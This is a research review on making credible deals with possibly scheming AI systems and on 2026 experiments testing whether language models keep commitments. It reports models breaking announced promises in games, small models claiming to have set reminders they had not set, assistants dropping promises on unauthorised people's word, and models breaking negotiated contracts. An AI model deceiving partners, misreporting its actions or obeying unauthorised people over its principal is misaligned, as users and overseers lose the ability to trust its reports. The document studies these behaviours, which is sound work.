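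The system has to perform first, like the first player in the trust game. It also has unusual reasons for doubt. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what a system sees and remembers, so it may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes rules for companies, meant to let models trust a genuine offer. Such a policy does little good unless the company keeps it even when lying would be convenient, and the system has some way of knowing this.

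Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* notes that people must offer better terms to a system that is unsure they will keep their promises. Suppose cooperating would lose the system 4 units of value, by its own standards. If it is certain that people will deliver, it will accept any offer worth more than 4. If it thinks there is only an even chance, it will need an offer worth more than 8.

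Retraining can raise the price again. Suppose the payment will go to whatever the system wants on payday, and there is also a 0.4 chance that the developer will change its goals before then. The system now needs more than 13, because 13 × 0.5 × 0.6 is only 3.9. But if the agreement names a cause that the system values today, retraining doesn't change what the payment is worth to it, and the price falls back to 8. A man who buys life insurance for his family reasons the same way. Naming the cause at the start would also let people check that they can accept how the money will be spent.

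A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* discusses the requirement that people can teach the system about the deal in a way that makes it keep the deal. If this teaching is a form of training, it might change the goals that made the deal attractive. The comment also suggests paying a system something for admitting that its goals are bad and more for convincing evidence, since it may be unable to prove the admission. Even the smaller payment would give a harmless system a reason to confess falsely.

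Current law gives the system little help. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin's view that the law doesn't treat AI agents as having rights or responsibilities. An A-corp could hold the payment and sue for it, but A-corps are only a proposal. People could instead put the money in a trust or foundation before the work starts. If this raised the system's estimated probability of being paid from 0.5 to 0.9, its price would fall from 8 to about 4.5. The system would then have to trust the trustees, and someone would need the power to act against them if they kept the money.

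*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete soon and verify, without long-term commitments by people. Short deals also leave less time for retraining. If people pay a system after each week of work, it can lose at most a week's pay, and they can lose at most a week's work if its goals change.

In a longer deal, the developer could retrain the system after it has done its work so that it waives the payment. The nobleman's wife had reason to ignore a release from her husband because his ideals had faded with age. Trustees would have a much stronger reason to ignore the system's waiver, because the developer who owed the payment would have trained the system to give it. A badly designed trust could even encourage retraining. If the money returns to the developer whenever the system fails to finish, the developer gains by making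 it fail, as the first player did by locking the farm gate. The agreement should require the trustees to pay for the work already done if the developer retrains the system partway through, with neither side owing the rest.

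## What experiments show about commitments by language models

Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether language models do what they said they would do. In most, the models played games for points. Some found that models broke more than half their commitments, but the studies differ considerably in what they count as a commitment and as breaking one.

### Announcements that the researchers assigned

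Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play six games, each played only once. In the diner's dilemma, for example, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. The cheap dish costs 2 and gives 5 units of enjoyment, and the expensive one costs 8 and gives 10. Five diners each net 3 if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one. But switching to the expensive dish always benefits a diner, because she gains 5 units of enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more.

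The researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. They covered every relevant combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five. The models' choices differed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

They sorted these deviations into four classes by their effects, assuming that the other players did what they had announced.

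| Class | Model's own payoff | The group | How often models took the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't rise | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't rise | No better off | 19.3% |

The weakest-link game shows how a deviation can be win-win. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, pays 2 per unit, and receives 3 times the lowest effort in the group. If a player has announced 5 and someone else has announced 2, dropping to 2 raises her payoff by 6 and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

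Not all of this probably measures promise-breaking. No diner wants another to order the expensive dish, so announcing a plan to order it isn't a promise. Yet half the announcements in that game were plans to order it, and a model that then ordered the cheap dish was counted as lying.

The researchers also assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them, so that every model faced the same choices. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably depart from its own too. But people in Vanberg's experiment were more likely to keep their own promises than promises someone else had made, and the same might be true of models. Deviating carried no penalty, there were no later rounds, and the prompt told each model to maximise its payout. Backward induction predicts that a selfish promisor will break her word under these conditions.

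Some models seem to have ignored the announcements. In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool, and a player always earns the most by keeping all five. Each announcement from 0 to 5 came up equally often, so a model that always contributed nothing would deviate from the announcement in five sixths of cases, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B all deviated 83% of the time.

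GPT-5.1 read the explanations that other models gave for 20,428 deviations from what they had announced, and rated how aware each model seemed of the breach. Most explanations from most models showed little or no awareness, and many never mentioned the announcement. But the models were asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model might have noticed the breach and left it out.

### Announcements that the models made

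In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models choose what to announce. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played the same six games in groups of five, for ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then privately chose what to do. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of them.

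When all five players were copies of one model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma but 15.3% in the weakest-link game. Claude broke none in the weakest-link game and 61.9% in a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss or everyone loses more. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%.

In the games with the most deviations, models had already described more than 90% of them in their private plans. These announcements were insincere from the start, so nothing about the model had to change before it broke them. In the volunteering game, however, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its deviations. When it deviated, it had usually announced what it meant to do and then did something else after hearing the others. A written plan may not reflect what determines a model's choice, though. The planning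 prompt also had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

Broken announcements sometimes hurt no one. Groups of five Llamas nearly always announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which earned them 2.99 each per round. Groups of five GPTs announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and earned 2. Players could also be honest without cooperating. When one Claude played with four GPTs, nearly all of them announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one in the first round. By the fourth round they had stopped offering to cooperate and were announcing the expensive dish, which they still ordered. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but everyone went on earning 2.

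A single Llama did badly among other models. With four Claudes it earned 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62 each, and with four GPTs it earned 0.82 to their 2.37. When the others announced that they would order the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it, but they ordered the expensive one. The gap remained after ten rounds, and Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues conclude that some models treat announcements as binding and others treat them as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and commit nobody. Llama treated other players' announcements as binding, but hardly its own, which were almost always false in the all-Llama groups. The earnings gap was also much smaller in the other games.

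Models can break far fewer promises than these figures suggest. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports on group games in which Qwen made 143 explicit promises, such as to contribute 15 tokens, and broke 13.3% of them, about ten times the rate of any other model. A selfish player can stay honest by making few promises, and Grok's rate of deception was just 0.9%, even though it cooperated only 16% of the time when it played without communication.

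### Promises a model has no means to keep

A user asks a chatbot to remind her tomorrow to pay the rent, and it agrees. But the chatbot runs only when she writes to it, so it can't send a reminder whatever it values. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, describe three ways in which such a promise can fail:

- **Capability:** the system has no tool for the job, as when it promises to email a summary but can't send email.
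- **Timing:** the system won't be running when it has to act, and it can't schedule anything.
- **Agency:** somebody else would have to act, as in "a colleague will call you back", and the system has no way to pass on the request.

In one experiment, four small open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters received 293 requests. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do later, 45.9% of replies failed. Most of these contained an empty promise, but in 8.7% of all replies the model claimed to have already done something it hadn't, such as setting a reminder. The failure rate was highest, at 82%, for requests to remember something for next time. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies. It usually said that it couldn't do what the user wanted, or explained how the user could do it without its help.

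Giving the small models a scheduler lowered their failure rate to 14.8%, but they didn't always use it. Even excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, they called neither tool for 7.6% of the promises that needed the scheduler or a reminder tool. The researchers then tried three remedies.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in wrongly refused requests, with a scheduler |
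|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | |
| State what the system can do later | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Tell it to use the tool or decline | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check each reply and rewrite bad ones | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

The last remedy looks best, but the same automatic checker both chose the replies to rewrite and scored the results. GPT-6.1 Sol was part of the checker, so it judged its own replies. The checker also tended to count harmless replies as failures. Tang and colleagues compared it with human judgements and estimated that the small models' original failure rate was at least 31.5%. The researchers had written more than half of the requests from templates, and these led to failure more often than real commands that people had given to voice assistants, which did so 26.2% of the time.

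### Dropping a promise on the wrong person's word

An assistant that can keep a promise also needs to know whether the promise still binds it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated a workplace chat in which several people share one assistant. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it promises to. Then somebody tells it not to book the room. As in most theories of promising, only Alice or someone she has authorised can release the assistant from its promise, although the employer may also set a policy. The assistant can go wrong by dropping the promise when someone unauthorised cancels, or by booking the room after Alice has cancelled.

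Six models went through 1,080 test episodes. The table gives the results when nobody had told them who could cancel.

| Model | Drops a promise nobody cancelled | Acts after a valid cancellation | Drops it, without asking, on an unauthorised person's or bot's word | Acts when a bystander revives a cancelled promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 18% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 53% | 19% | 100% |
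| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 32% | 61% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% | 8% |

Small models often lost track of the cancellation. Qwen3.5-9B would tell Alice it understood and wouldn't book the room, then book it a few messages later when the agenda was final. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this after Alice herself had plainly cancelled. But it dropped the promise 89% of the time when an unauthorised colleague directly told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 83% of the time. Sol's overall figure is lower because it usually checked with Alice if the colleague only hinted. Llama's 61% probably reflects forgetting more than obedience, since it dropped promises just as often when nobody had cancelled them.

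The researchers then added a paragraph saying who could cancel and telling the assistant to check with the requester if anyone else tried. The share of episodes that Qwen3.8-27B handled correctly rose from 35% to 63%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rose from 50% to 81%. The added paragraph did little for the small models that lost track of cancellations, and it made GPT-6 Luna more likely to act after a valid cancellation, raising the rate from 21% to 49%.

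Letting a model keep its own list of promises, with the current status of each, had almost the opposite effect. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise after 6% of valid cancellations, down from 67%. But without the rule, models also recorded unauthorised cancellations as valid, and most models wrongly dropped more promises than before. With both the list and the rule, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, compared with 49% with the rule alone. The other four models tested with both improved by 4 to 10 percentage points.

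The list has to show whether the promise is still open. When the researchers supplied a list that named only the person the assistant owed the promise to, Gemma acted on the promise after 74% of valid cancellations, up from 53%. That list still showed the promise as open after it was cancelled.

Wei and colleagues scripted the conversations, including the assistant's promise, so the study doesn't show what models would promise on their own. One task left out information that the assistant needed, which accounts for some of the forgetting. Most runs had the models' extended reasoning switched off. Switching it on halved how often Qwen3.5-9B acted after a valid cancellation, but made it more likely to drop promises no matter who told it to.

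### Which failures involve unstable values

None of these failures requires a change of values. A chatbot that can't send a reminder tomorrow would fail even if sending it were its only goal. An assistant that books the room after acknowledging Alice's cancellation has lost track of a fact. The models that contributed nothing regardless of what they had announced seem not to have recognised the announcement as a reason to act. A model that announces the cheap dish while planning to order the expensive one pursues the aim in its prompt throughout, like the selfish promisor whose hazard of change is zero.

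The assistant that obeys whichever colleague spoke last comes closest to being unstable, because other people can easily change what it does. Yet its disposition to obey them may be stable. The changes over ten rounds of the diner's dilemma look more like reconsideration, since the models had seen what the others did.

None of these four studies retrained a model or rewrote its instructions between the promise and the time to keep it, so their results can't be used to estimate the hazard *h*. To test this directly, researchers would have a model make a promise, change its values by training it further on something unrelated, and then check whether it kept the promise. They would also have to give the model a record of the promise and the means to keep it, since otherwise it might fail only because it lacked one of these.

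A penalty also won't prevent most of these failures. It can't make a chatbot without a scheduler act later, and it won't deter an assistant that has lost track of its commitments. It should work best on a model that breaks commitments because it benefits from doing so.

### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting selfish models to cooperate. Six models played four games, including a trust game in which both players choose at once. In one arrangement, the models proposed and voted on contracts that would automatically move points between players depending on what each did. In another, they proposed and voted on a mediator, a published plan that would choose for any player who handed over the decision. Scores run from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates.

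| Arrangement | Average score | After better-scoring models displace the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a record of their past play | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| The same, with their past partners' records too | 0.23 | Not calculated |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation, though this is less certain for the shorter record. In the experiments, reputation worked worst, and it worked even less well when the models had more information. When models met new partners each round, they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. A mediator works like Schelling's delegate and a contract works like a bond, and neither requires the other player to work out what a model is like. But enforcement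 in these games was perfect and free, and every model had instructions to maximise its own points.

Enforcement helped less when the contract was in ordinary language. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), six models each played a board game against a copy of themselves. Players pay coloured chips to move and can promise to pay for each other's later moves. Without contracts, the models failed to keep 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B had departed least from its assigned announcements in the one-shot games, so a model's record in one game may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

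When a program enforced the contracts, the players' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model decided at each turn what it covered, both finished only 46% of the time. The contracts seldom covered every move the players needed, but players with ordinary-language contracts often refused further trades, saying they already had an agreement.

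Many business contracts have no program to enforce them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models play a customer and a supplier who negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks. Nothing stopped either side from breaking it. This tests promise-keeping better than the announcement games do, because the models agree on the terms themselves and each side wants the other to perform. Models broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of episodes, and still broke some when the contracts were easy to keep. Instructions not to defect, or institutional incentives against it, cut the rate to 2.8 to 13.1%, but the models then earned considerably less. A firm that uses such a model to deal with suppliers therefore has a reason to leave out the instruction, unless somebody can hold the firm to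 its model's contracts.
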